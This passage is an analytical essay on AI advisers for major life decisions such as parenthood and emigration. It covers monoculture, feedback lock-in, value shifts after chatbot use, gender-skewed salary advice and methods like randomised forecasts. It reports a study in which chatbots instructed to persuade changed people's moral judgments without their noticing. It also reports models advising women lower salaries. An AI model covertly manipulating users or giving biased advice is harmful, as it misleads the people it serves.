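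Hedden and Raghavan's argument about combining models applies better here. In their simulations of firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's separate estimates chose the best people. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. An average of several good parenthood models would probably serve Ruth better than any one of them. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such combinations are always practical, because someone has to collect the separate information first.

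They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom a shared algorithm overlooks. Competition would put less pressure on a parenthood adviser, because its users would wait years to judge the advice, and those it discouraged from having children would never find out what parenthood would have been like for them.

Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it may stop people from trying good options. In their model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two options, each taking the one with the better record so far. Under monoculture, everyone sees all the earlier results. Without it, people belong to separate groups, and each group sees only its own results and a small starting sample shared by all. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone who sees that record may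 avoid the option and never produce the results that would correct the record. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough time, separate groups are more likely to generate the evidence needed to identify the better option.

The proof assumes that anyone can choose either option, so it suits parenthood better than hiring. In the earlier example, 60% of the group would be glad to become parents, and advisers recommend parenthood if at least half of their reports are favourable. If five advisers had 20 reports each, any one of them would have about a one in eight chance of starting out too pessimistic, but the chance that all five would is about one in 30,000. Some people would therefore almost certainly be encouraged to become parents and later report on parenthood. A single adviser with all 100 reports would start out too pessimistic about one time in 60, but it would then discourage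 the entire group.

Separate advisers would therefore mislead more people at the start, about one in eight on average. A pessimistic adviser that never saw the others' reports could also keep discouraging its own users. The proof concerns whether the evidence exists somewhere in society, not whether it reaches the people who need it. People would benefit from the variety only if someone compared the advisers' records.

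Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single algorithm can also learn by observing people who ignore its recommendations, or by deliberately recommending options that look slightly worse. With parenthood, the people who ignore discouraging advice may be unusually keen to have children. Deliberate trials are also harder to justify. Netflix can show someone a less promising film to learn whether she likes it, but an adviser that encouraged Ruth to have a child in order to collect better data would expose her to a lifelong risk for the benefit of later users.

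## Whether chatbot advice draws people's values together

The simulated film viewers had fixed tastes, so they could become more alike only in what they chose. People who discuss a job or a child with a chatbot might also become more alike in what they care about. For that to happen, chatbots would have to favour some values over others, and users would have to come to share that preference. If developers then trained new models on what those users wrote, the effect could build up. Researchers have looked for each of these steps, but in different models and different people.

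### The values that models favour

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, one about careers, one about friendship, one focused on men and one on women. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, here fulfilment for moving and stability for staying. The researchers then grouped the 2,288 different values under four headings: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. Finally, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to pick one option per dilemma without giving a reason.

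Growth came first and connection last for all three models, though growth's lead over achievement was within the margin of error. The published differences imply that growth won about 55% to 58% of its comparisons with the other values, while connection won only about 38% to 43%. The preference for growth over connection appeared on every forum, but DeepSeek's preference on the men's forum was too small to be statistically clear.

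If different companies' models lean the same way, Ruth could not avoid that lean by asking a second chatbot. But two models could each choose growth 56% of the time and still give different answers to many individual dilemmas.

Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with people's, so it is also unclear whether the models favour growth more than people do. If most people's friends would also tell them to take the better job, a chatbot that agreed would be repeating common advice. The options were not equally good apart from the values behind them. For example, someone who asks whether to drop a friend who keeps insulting her is choosing between loyalty and her own well-being. A model that tells her to end the friendship may be responding to the insults, not undervaluing friendship. The models did respond to context, choosing security more often and growth less often on the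 women's forum than on the careers forum.

A forced choice is also unlike most advice. When models could answer freely in Cahyono and Subramanian's tests, they rarely told users what to do. The lean could still affect which considerations a chatbot mentions first or discusses at length, but the Reddit test did not measure that.

### A shift that faded within the session

*Deflecting the Value Compass* tested whether talking with a chatbot changes people's values when the chatbot is not trying to persuade them. Two hundred American adults each read three strangers' dilemmas. In one, a better-paid job would have meant leaving a city the writer preferred. After each dilemma, participants wrote the advice they would give and filled in a questionnaire about their own values, rating short descriptions of people on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me."

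Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think, without recommending a decision or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed text about it, which the researchers had compiled from all three models' answers. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The main outcome was personal focus, the weight a person gives to independence, novelty, success and status, minus the weight they give to tradition, security and other people's welfare. Personal focus rose 0.43 points more among ChatGPT users than among the readers, 0.38 more among Claude users and 0.31 more among Gemini users. These are small to medium effects, about the size psychologists get when they deliberately try to change which values people consider important.

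By the end of the third task, in a session that typically took 29 minutes, the chatbot groups and the readers no longer clearly differed. About two-thirds of the gap closed because the chatbot users moved back towards their earlier scores, and the rest because the readers' personal focus kept rising. This result counts against any simple claim that an ordinary chatbot conversation lastingly changes someone's values.

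The direction of the shift seems to match the models' preference for growth over connection only loosely. Most of the rise came from success and status, which are closer to achievement than to growth in the Reddit study's scheme. Participants' ratings of concern for others hardly fell, except relative to their other ratings, which had risen. The chatbot users also spent about four minutes longer on the second task than the readers, so the extra time to think might have caused some of the shift.

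### Moving together without becoming alike

If everyone's personal focus rises by 0.4 points, the differences between people stay the same. The researchers therefore tested for convergence separately and detected none in how participants ranked their values. The advice participants wrote did not become more alike either. They did borrow words and ideas from the chatbot, but they borrowed different things because they had asked different questions. Each person's advice overlapped more with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma.

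By the third task, people who had used a chatbot differed less than the readers did in how strongly they favoured some values over others. For example, one person might rate success two points above tradition and another only half a point above it. Gaps of this kind narrowed, although people's rankings did not converge. The contrast between the groups arose partly because the readers had become more varied. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest convergence in rankings or advice.

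Political conversations show a similar pattern. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared the effects of talking to six models with those of deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss policies with one another. The six models shifted people's beliefs in much the same way on each of 12 topics, but supporters of opposing parties moved closer together only after the human discussions. Chatbots can therefore influence people in similar ways without reducing their disagreements.

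### When a change lasts

A chatbot instructed to persuade can have a longer-lasting effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people judged a set of moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to make their judgments stricter or more lenient, and another four with a chatbot that had no such instructions. Judgments moved in the intended direction only after the persuasive conversations, and the change was larger two weeks later. Participants didn't notice the persuasion and found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

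Two differences may explain why this change lasted and the shift in personal focus did not. The persuasive chatbot argued for a position, while the other chatbots had instructions not to. The moral study also asked people again about particular scenarios, and someone can remember a new opinion about a case without reordering their values. The study was small, and people's views on how severely to punish wrongdoing did not change.

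Neither experiment covers someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year. Each brief shift might fade before the next, or people might gradually come to hold the values they keep expressing. The participants in *Deflecting the Value Compass* were advising strangers. A person deciding about her own marriage has more at stake, which could make her either more resistant to a chatbot's emphasis or more willing to keep talking to it.

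### Different advice for men and women

A chatbot that gives different groups different advice could make people within each group more alike while pushing the groups apart. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested whether models advise otherwise identical men and women differently about negotiating a job offer. In the first test, the user stated their gender and asked an open question. Across 6,000 queries, the models recommended salaries that were $2,408 higher on average for men than for women.

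The second test used 80,000 queries to four models and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. Every model recommended a higher salary for men, but the gap varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended $15,915 more on average, while Llama 3.3 70B recommended $1,594 more. The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They gave 14 higher priority for men, including share options, relocation assistance and severance pay, and ten higher priority for women, led by remote work and parental leave.

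Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each item with being a family's breadwinner or its main caregiver. The more people associated an item with caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women, with a correlation of −0.71 between the models' priority for men and the caregiving ratings. Such advice about relocation and parental leave could make a man slightly more likely to move for work and a woman slightly more likely to plan her job around children.

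An overall measure of similarity can miss this pattern completely. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men would put flexibility first when negotiating, and everyone else would put pay first. After they take a chatbot's advice, 80% of women and 20% of men put flexibility first. The table shows the chance that two people have the same priority, in a population with equal numbers of men and women.

| Pair of people | Before advice | After advice |
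|---|---|---|
| Two women, or two men | 50.5% | 68% |
| A woman and a man | 49.5% | 32% |
| Any two people | 50% | 50% |

The overall share of people who put flexibility first is half both before and after the advice. A developer who checked only that figure would conclude that the advice had not affected variety, even though women had become more like each other and less like men.

These percentages are invented, and the real effect may be much smaller. Born and colleagues measured only the advice, not whether anyone followed it, and most differences for individual items were modest. The users in their tests also said nothing about their families or what they wanted. Someone who told the chatbot that she had no children and hoped to become a director might get different advice.

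The models may be predicting real preferences, since women may on average value flexibility more than men do. But Born and colleagues argue that an average is a poor basis for advising someone who has revealed nothing about her wishes. They also say that preferences depend partly on circumstances, and cite research in which the difference between men and women shrank when people saw what family-friendly terms would cost them in long-term pay.

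Retraining would make this defence harder to assess. If women followed the advice, more of them would negotiate for remote work and fewer for shares. Records of those negotiations would then show a wider difference between men and women, which a later model trained on them could predict accurately. Nobody could tell from the records alone how much of the difference came from women's own preferences and how much from the earlier advice.

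### How trust and feedback could lock in a belief

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider what happens when people learn from an AI system that is also learning from them. They hypothesize that this feedback will eventually make a population converge on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. They use "lock-in" for a state in which a belief or value becomes dominant and persistent while alternatives fade.

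In their Bayesian model, people weight each piece of evidence by how reliable it seems. Suppose 100 people want to estimate an unknown number, such as the share of parents who are glad they had children. In each round, every person gets a new piece of evidence that is accurate on average but contains random error. Each person then tells an AI adviser what they believe and how confident they are. The adviser combines everyone's beliefs and sends the result back.

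Everyone mistakenly treats the adviser's answer as independent evidence. The answer already reflects Ruth's earlier belief, so when she adds the answer to what she knows, she counts some of her evidence twice. She then reports her increased confidence to the adviser, which passes it on to everyone else.

Whether the double counting takes over depends on how much the people and the adviser trust each other. Let λ₁ be the fraction of each person's stated confidence that the adviser accepts, and λ₂ the fraction of the adviser's stated confidence that each person accepts. The critical point is (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1, where *N* counts the people and the one adviser.

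With 100 people and both fractions at 0.1, the group is exactly at this point. If each person starts with one unit of confidence, the adviser accepts a tenth of a unit from each, or ten units in total. Each person then accepts a tenth of that total, which equals the one unit they started with.

If people trusted the adviser a little more, so that they got back 1.1 units, the recycled confidence would grow by 10% on every round trip and be nearly 14,000 times larger after 100. New evidence arrives at a steady rate and could never catch up, so the group would stay close to whatever it believed early on. If people got back 0.9 units, the recycled confidence would shrink toward zero and the group would converge on the truth. Lock-in therefore requires both feedback and too much trust. If the adviser learned nothing from its users, or they ignored it, they would get back nothing.

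Qiu and colleagues prove that above the critical point the group has no chance of settling on exactly the right answer, but its answer can still be close. If each person's first piece of evidence is typically off by ten percentage points in a random direction, the average for 100 people is off by only about one, so the group would be nearly right, though far too confident. A large error is more likely if people's early evidence is wrong in the same direction, for example because all of them have heard only from people who were keen to become parents.

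The critical point may also be harder to reach than it looks. With a million users, even tiny amounts of trust would seem to be enough, but only if the adviser treats each user's view as separate evidence. If it averaged their views, so that each of 100 people counted for a hundredth, the formula would reduce to λ₂ > 1. Lock-in would then occur only if people gave the adviser's stated confidence more weight than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to reduce their trust as a group grows, and that fact-checking and knowledge the AI gains independently of its users can work against lock-in.

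The model also assumes that there is a right answer, but there may not be one to whether Ruth should care more about her career or about family life. Losing variety in values like these could still be a problem, but the proof would not show that people had converged on a mistake.

### Simulated groups that reached agreement

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the process in ordinary language. They had a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with different opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinion and sent back a combined view. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert and revised their opinions after consulting it.

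The simulated people converged on all four topics. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the two most extreme positions, each group ended near 0.1 or 0.9. In the run for which the researchers show individual opinions, the group's average moved from about 0.5 to around 0.9, whereas simple averaging would have left it in the middle.

The simulation left out much of what keeps real people's views different. The simulated people gained no new evidence from their own lives, and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority. The repeated movement to extremes might also reflect how GPT-4.1-Nano summarises and revises opinions. The results show that the process can produce lock-in among language models, but they are weak evidence about whether, or how quickly, it would happen among people.

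### What happened when ChatGPT's versions changed

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by studying WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT on a separate website over about a year. They extracted concepts from the conversations and focused on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of variety uses a tree with specific concepts at the bottom and broad categories at the top. Variety is high if two randomly chosen concepts usually share only a very broad category.

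They first checked whether variety fell over time. On the main measure, it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, the cheaper model, so general chatbot use did not have a consistent effect.

The more direct test of feedback used the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If new versions learn from people whom old versions influenced, variety might start falling faster after a switch. The researchers looked for a sudden bend in the trend, reasoning that most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could study. For the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch, however, only one of the five other measures showed a statistically clear fall, and one pointed towards more variety.

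A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users, so a change in who used the site is less likely to explain its results. All six measures suggested that variety fell after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

The bends in the trend could have causes other than retraining on influenced users. A new version may refuse more political questions, write differently or be better at certain tasks, any of which could change what people ask about. A news event near one of the dates could do the same. GPT-4 users might also have moved some kinds of work to the cheaper model. The GPT-4 records also have a four-month gap. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

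They also did not measure what the new versions had learned from earlier users. OpenAI may not have trained on these particular conversations, so the test relies on WildChat users resembling ChatGPT users in general. The results are consistent with a complete feedback loop, but the step in which people's changed views enter the next model is an assumption.

The measure also records which subjects people raise, not what they think about them. If 1,000 users all ask about abortion, variety is low even if they disagree completely, and a group with identical political views would show more variety by also asking about taxes, prayer and immigration. A narrower range of subjects could be an early sign that values are converging, but it could also mean that more users were assigned the same essay.

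### Values in a chat and values after a transition

Questionnaire answers given minutes after a chat may differ from the values someone develops by living with a decision. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* describes adults' values as relatively stable, but lists marriage, parenthood and retirement among the events that may change them. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* cites studies in which people's values changed after they moved to another country, and others on serious illness and war. The proposed explanation is that people adapt to new conditions, which takes much longer than a chat.

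It is hard to tell whether a transition changes people's values or whether people with certain values choose to make it. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes a study of police trainees in England, whom researchers questioned before training and nine months after it. The trainees seemed to develop further the values they already considered important. *Parent-child proximity and personality* found that adults with certain values tended to live farther from their parents. But it measured values and distance at the same time, so it could not show whether people moved away because of their values or changed their values after moving.

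A brief shift in someone's values could still have lasting consequences if they act on it quickly. Suppose Claire spends an evening discussing her ambitions with a chatbot, feels unusually keen to get ahead and resigns before going to bed. Her ambition might return to its usual level by morning, but she would already have resigned. If she then spent five years as a florist, the work and the people she met could change what she cares about. A single evening's mood should matter less for a decision that takes months, such as whether to have a child.

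Advice could also draw people's values together after the conversation, by changing how they live. If chatbots persuaded many people to move to large cities for work, the movers might come to value independence more because they were living similar lives far from their families, even if none of them remembered the advice. Researchers would find no convergence if they surveyed the movers right after the chat, but might find it five years later.

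## Ways to detect and weaken the loop

A survey of people who left home on a chatbot's advice might show, five years later, that their values had become more alike, but not whether the advice was responsible. To find that out, researchers would need to know what advice each person received and how similar people fared after different advice, or none. Developers trying to correct a chatbot's mistakes also have less to learn from when it discourages people from leaving, because fewer people leave and report how it went.

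No single method deals with all four effects of advice, and each needs different data.

| Method | Data it needs | Effects it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Recording each forecast | Each person's facts, forecast and later outcome | How the transition turns out |
| Testing random forecasts | Outcomes after forecasts chosen by chance | How the transition turns out, who makes it |
| Random encouragement | Reports from people the adviser would normally discourage | Who makes the transition |
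| Robust retraining | Facts about everyone, and limits on the missing outcomes | Who makes the transition |
| Comparison surveys | Reports from people who did not use the adviser | Who makes the transition, how it turns out, what people value |
| Varying use between regions | Outcomes from places with few users and places with many | Congestion |
| Showing a range of reports | Accounts from people who did and did not make the transition | Who makes the transition, what people value |

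### Recording each forecast

If developers keep only the facts about Ruth and her later report, they cannot tell how her forecast affected her. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) propose adding the forecast to each record and fitting a second model that takes it as an input. This model estimates E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], the average outcome for people with facts *x* if they were given the forecast *ŷ*. Before releasing a new adviser, developers could then estimate how it would change outcomes. Kim and Perdomo's proof about such models relies on data from randomised decisions, whereas Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ask when ordinary records are enough.

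Records of forecasts and outcomes are often not enough to tell whether the forecasts affected the outcomes, because an adviser's forecast is usually a fixed function of the person's facts. Suppose *x* measures how much someone wanted a child, from 0 to 1, and the share who are later glad to be parents is 0.2 + 0.3*x* + 0.4*t*, where *t* is the forecast. If the adviser always sets *t* equal to *x*, the share in the records is 0.2 + 0.7*x*. The records would look the same if the whole 0.7*x* came from wanting a child, or if it all came from the forecast. More records would not help, because people with the same facts always get the same forecast.

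Adding a little random variation to the forecasts solves this. If some people with *x* = 0.5 get a forecast of 40% and others get 60%, then 51% of the first group and 59% of the second are glad. Raising the forecast by 20 points raises the share who are glad by 8 points, which recovers the 0.4 in the formula. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the idea on American census data to which they had added artificial forecast effects. When the forecasts were a fixed linear function of the facts about each person, the second model predicted outcomes under a new adviser less accurately with the forecasts as an input than without them. With even a small amount of random noise in the forecasts, including them improved its predictions.

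Developers can sometimes measure the effect of advice without randomizing it. If an adviser recommends parenthood only when its forecast is above 50%, people at 49% and 51% are almost alike but receive opposite advice, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the advice. The result applies only to people near the cutoff, unless the advice affects everyone equally. Developers can also detect the forecast's influence when the forecast depends on people's characteristics in a more complicated way than the outcome otherwise would. For example, if satisfaction would otherwise change in a straight line with age but the forecast follows a curve, a curve in reported satisfaction reveals the forecast's influence. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think such differences in complexity are likely in practice. This seems a weak basis for conclusions about parenthood, since nobody knows how simple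 the relationship between age and satisfaction is.

The method also needs outcomes for everyone who received a forecast, including those who stayed childless. If encouraging forecasts lead more hesitant people to have children, comparing parents alone would confuse a change in who becomes a parent with a change in how parenthood goes. Developers would do better to ask everyone how satisfied they are with their decision. That means keeping private conversations linked to identifiable people for five years or more, which some users would reasonably refuse.

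### Testing with random forecasts

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes a test that developers could run before releasing an adviser. The test randomly assigns each person one of two forecasts, regardless of their circumstances, and later compares the two groups' outcomes. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would usually produce, the forecasts probably affected them.

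They also derive how many people the test needs. If *s* is the sum of the two groups' success rates and *d* is the difference between them, each group needs about 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²) people. Suppose 55% of people are glad after an encouraging forecast and 45% after a discouraging one, as in the earlier example of two forecasts that both come true. The formula then gives 192 people per group. At that size, an average result only just counts as significant, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly twice as many people.

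Detecting smaller effects requires far larger groups. If the two rates were 51% and 49%, the formula would give about 4,800 people per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of people available. In their simulations, even 10,000 people per group were too few when the two rates were almost equal.

They found no existing data set made for studying such effects, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items on the page at random. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. This result shows that the test can work on real records, but it provides little evidence about value forecasts, because an item's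 position is not a forecast about the customer.

A negative result would be hard to interpret even with a large sample. If an encouraging forecast left confident people ten points better off and anxious people ten points worse off because they were disappointed, the average difference could be zero. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can miss effects that vary between people, and they leave delayed outcomes for later work. With parenthood, developers would have to wait years for the result or judge the adviser on early reports from parents who are tired from caring for a newborn.

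*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for whether predictions change who turns up. The test divides cases into bands by some characteristic, imposes a different prediction on each band, and swaps the predictions after a set period. If one kind of case becomes more common whenever it receives a particular prediction, the predictions are probably influencing who arrives. In simulations, longer periods made real effects easier to detect, and the test raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs without any effect. An adviser's developers could use the test to check whether discouraged single people stop consulting the adviser, a change they would notice much sooner than regret.

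### Encouraging people to fill a gap in the data

Randomness can also restore missing reports. In the earlier example, an adviser discouraged an entire group because it put their chance of being glad at 45%, when the true figure was 60%. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) gives a similar example in lending. If a lender starts with a high cutoff and learns only from the applicants it approves, its later rules can be useless. Giving every applicant some chance of approval, which machine-learning researchers call exploration, avoids this.

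Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, weighs the harm exploration can do against its later benefits. In his scoring, adapted here to parenthood, having a child counts as +0.5 for someone who is glad they did and −0.5 for someone who is not, while staying childless counts as 0. Suppose the developers think that either 30% or 60% of a group would be glad, with equal probability. Their best estimate is 45%, so an adviser with a 50% cutoff would discourage everyone in the group.

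If they instead encourage 100 people and all of them have a child, they should expect 45 to be glad and 55 not to be, for a score of −5. From the 100 reports, the adviser would almost certainly learn which figure was right. If it was 60%, encouraging the next 1,000 people would add 100 to the score. If it was 30%, the adviser would go back to discouraging people and add nothing. The average gain from the next 1,000 people is therefore 50, ten times the expected loss from the first 100.

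Wei proves that when later people count for somewhat less than earlier ones, the best policy starts lenient and becomes stricter as reports accumulate. This policy needs no randomness, since the developers lower the cutoff for groups they know little about. If everyone counts equally over an unlimited future, the best policy always gives people some chance of acceptance.

Two of Wei's assumptions fit parenthood badly. In his model, each outcome arrives before the next decision, but an adviser could encourage users for five years before the first considered reports came in. Scoring childlessness as 0 also treats every childless life as equally good. Wei acknowledges that nobody can know what is lost by turning someone down, because nobody sees what would have happened.

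### Whether to randomise advice about a child or a move

Although the average gain is 50, the first 100 people could fare badly. If the true figure was 30%, 70 of them would have a child and not be glad, and later users' benefits would not compensate them. Their children, who had no say in the experiment, would grow up with parents who wished they had chosen differently. Ruth would also expect the adviser to consider her interests. If it encouraged her because the developers needed data, it would be misleading her about its reason.

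However, an adviser that never explores can also harm people. If it wrongly discourages everyone in a group, some miss a life they would have been glad of, and they can't complain because they never find out. When developers don't know which advice is better, randomising it exposes people to no greater expected harm than choosing one version for everyone. Medical researchers use the same reasoning to justify randomised trials, but they also require informed consent.

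Users who know that the advice is random may ignore it, but hiding this from them would be deceptive. An experiment by the economist Steven Levitt suggests that this problem with consent is less severe than it seems. *To Change, or Not to Change?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how he invited undecided people to toss a virtual coin on a website. Heads meant a recommendation to make a change, and the decisions ranged from divorce to hair colour.

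Levitt (2021), in *Heads or Tails*, found that advice influenced people even though they knew it came from a coin toss. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, people whose toss favored change were more likely to make the change than those whose toss favored staying put. They were also more satisfied with their decisions and happier six months later. Unlike the chatbot studies, this experiment followed people from advice on a major decision to their later judgment of it, but it did not test advice from an AI.

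The result doesn't justify pushing everyone towards change. The participants were undecided volunteers who reported their own happiness, and those who were pleased with a change may have been more willing to answer the survey. Six months is also too soon to judge many decisions. Having a child can't be undone, whereas someone who regrets quitting a job can look for another.

Randomly encouraging Ruth to have a child against the developers' best estimate would therefore be very hard to defend, even with her consent. Randomising Priya's advice is easier to defend. She has already decided to emigrate, and if two regions look equally good for her, recommending either one would be honest. She could also move again, though that would take money and effort. Randomly encouraging someone to emigrate in the first place would be closer to Ruth's case, especially if it meant selling a home or separating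 a family.

### Milder kinds of variation

Developers could ask some users to let chance decide whether the adviser's summary leans for or against a transition. It would make more sense to choose groups with few reports than groups whose forecasts are near the cutoff, say between 45% and 55%, because a forecast of 20% based on ten parents is much less certain than one of 45% based on thousands. Randomising only near the cutoff would include the group whose estimate was 45% but miss a group whose estimate was wrongly 20%.

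They could also vary the order of the options. Priya's adviser could shuffle three regions whose predicted incomes differed by only a few hundred dollars, and record which order she saw. Since French job seekers clicked more on vacancies near the top of a list, the order would probably affect some choices, and nobody would lose an option. A decision about having a child has fewer options to reorder, but an adviser could vary whether it described a 70% chance of being glad or a 30% chance of not being glad. Both descriptions are true, though giving both would be more informative.

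A third option is to withhold the forecast from a random selection of consenting users and give them general information instead. Comparing them with the other consenting users would show what difference the forecast made, which can't be learned from retraining alone. Some would drop out or ask another chatbot, making the forecast's effect look smaller than it was. Participants might also be less worried about the decision than most people.

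None of these comparisons would measure congestion. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that changing one person's forecast can have a different effect from changing everyone's, because people influence one another. If an adviser withheld its list from one accountant in ten, the other nine could still crowd into the same city and lower the wages of all ten. To measure congestion, developers would have to advise a larger share of people in some regions than in others, as the Danish job search trial did.

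### Retraining for the worst case

Developers who are unwilling to randomise can retrain more cautiously. Valdrighi and colleagues tested one such method in a simulated lending market. It uses real outcomes for accepted people. For everyone else, it sets a lower and an upper bound on the chance of a good outcome, then fits the model to limit its error if the true chance lies at whichever bound would make that error larger.

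The bounds come from similar people whose outcomes are known. Suppose 60% of parents who had a first child at 35 are glad, and the developers assume that this share changes by at most three percentage points for each year of age. Without any reports from people who had a first child at 40, the developers could say that between 45% and 75% of those parents would be glad. If they assumed the share could change by up to ten points a year, the range would be 10% to 100%.

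Robust retraining can prevent extreme mistakes. In Valdrighi and colleagues' example, everyone has a good outcome, but ordinary retraining ends up giving nine people in ten a 5% chance of one. If the developers used robust retraining and assumed nothing about this group, setting its bounds at 0% and 100%, the forecasts would settle at about 47% for the group and 53% for everyone else. The average error across the population would be 0.74 instead of 2.75. But 47% is still below the cutoff, so the adviser would keep discouraging the same people and receive no reports from them. Robust retraining makes the adviser less confident about what it has not seen, but someone still has to decide what it should recommend when it is unsure.

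In the lending simulation, the bounds became quite narrow, putting the average rejected applicant's chance of repayment between about 16% and 24% after 400 rounds. Valdrighi and colleagues had given the method the correct limit on how fast repayment could change between similar applicants. Setting the limit 50% too high left the model somewhat farther from the one full information would have produced, while setting it 50% too low left the model closer, although a limit that is too low removes the mathematical guarantee. The average error was the same to three decimal places in every case.

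Nobody can learn this limit from accepted applicants alone, because two populations could match among accepted people and differ completely among the rest. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore also estimated it from applicants the simulated lender accepted at random. The correct value was 0.15, but the estimates averaged 0.46 with 200 random applicants and 0.21 with 10,000. Robust retraining may therefore still need some of the random acceptances it was meant to avoid, unless an expert can supply a limit.

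Bounds for lives people never lived would be much wider than those for loans. The simulated lender based its decisions only on each applicant's credit score and group. Parents also differ from childless people in ways that no record contains, such as how determined they were to have a child. In the earlier example, 20% of a group became parents despite the advice, and 90% of them were glad. If the developers assume nothing about the other 80%, the share of the whole group who would be glad could be anywhere from 18% to 98%. That range is correct, but it gives Ruth almost no help with her decision.

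### People the adviser has not influenced

Developers could also survey people who never consulted the adviser to learn who becomes a parent without its encouragement and how parenthood turns out for them. Researchers could measure people's values before the decision and several years after it to check whether users were becoming similar faster than non-users. They would need to do this within groups as well as overall, since advice can make women more like each other and men more like each other while making the two groups more different.

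This source of data shrinks as the adviser becomes popular. In a survey of 10,000 new parents, 9,000 would be non-users if 10% had consulted it, but only 500 if 95% had. If 2% of parents were single and in their late thirties, like the group in the earlier example, those 500 would include about ten of them. The 500 would probably also be unusual, perhaps because they distrusted technology or had never doubted that they wanted children.

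The adviser can also influence non-users. In the Italian study, people were more likely to have a child after their colleagues did, so advice that changed one worker's decision could also affect their colleagues' decisions. Someone who has never discussed children with a chatbot may still have read a forum post written with a chatbot's help.

Surveys from before the adviser existed are free of its influence, but they become outdated as childcare, housing and work change. A better plan would be to randomly select a comparison group from willing users and follow them for years without giving them forecasts. Developers would have to start before most people relied on the adviser, when they would see the least need for such a group.

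### Showing a range of reports

The adviser could show Ruth ten parents' accounts, seven from people who were glad to have had children and three from people who were not, instead of a single forecast of 70%. It could also include accounts from people who had stayed childless. Ruth would then see what the parents who regretted it had found hard, and could judge whether the same things would trouble her. Two users with the same profile might read the same accounts and choose differently, which could preserve some of the variety that a shared recommendation would remove.

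The experiment with simulated future selves provides some evidence that seeing several possibilities changes how people choose. Some participants met a self for each of their own two options and a third self living a life the system had suggested. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that these participants adopted a new option seven times as often as the control group. The groups were small, so the ratio could depend on a handful of people, but it suggests that an adviser can broaden the options someone considers as well as narrow them.

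The future selves were fictional, and the experiment didn't compare a range of real accounts with a numerical forecast or show whether people who saw several futures were more satisfied with their choices later. A vivid story about a sleepless year might affect Ruth more than seven calm reports of contentment. The adviser's choice of accounts would also have considerable influence, and if it had already discouraged people like Ruth from having children, it might have no accounts from parents like her to show.

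Choosing the accounts at random would limit that influence and provide the variation needed to estimate the effect of advice. If 70% of the available parents' accounts were favourable and each user saw ten, about 15% of users would see five or fewer favourable ones, and another 15% would see nine or more. Every account would be true, and developers could record which ones each person read. But Ruth might decide against having a child because her ten accounts happened to include five from unhappy parents. The adviser could reduce that risk by also telling her the overall share, but this would weaken the variation that the developers hoped to study.
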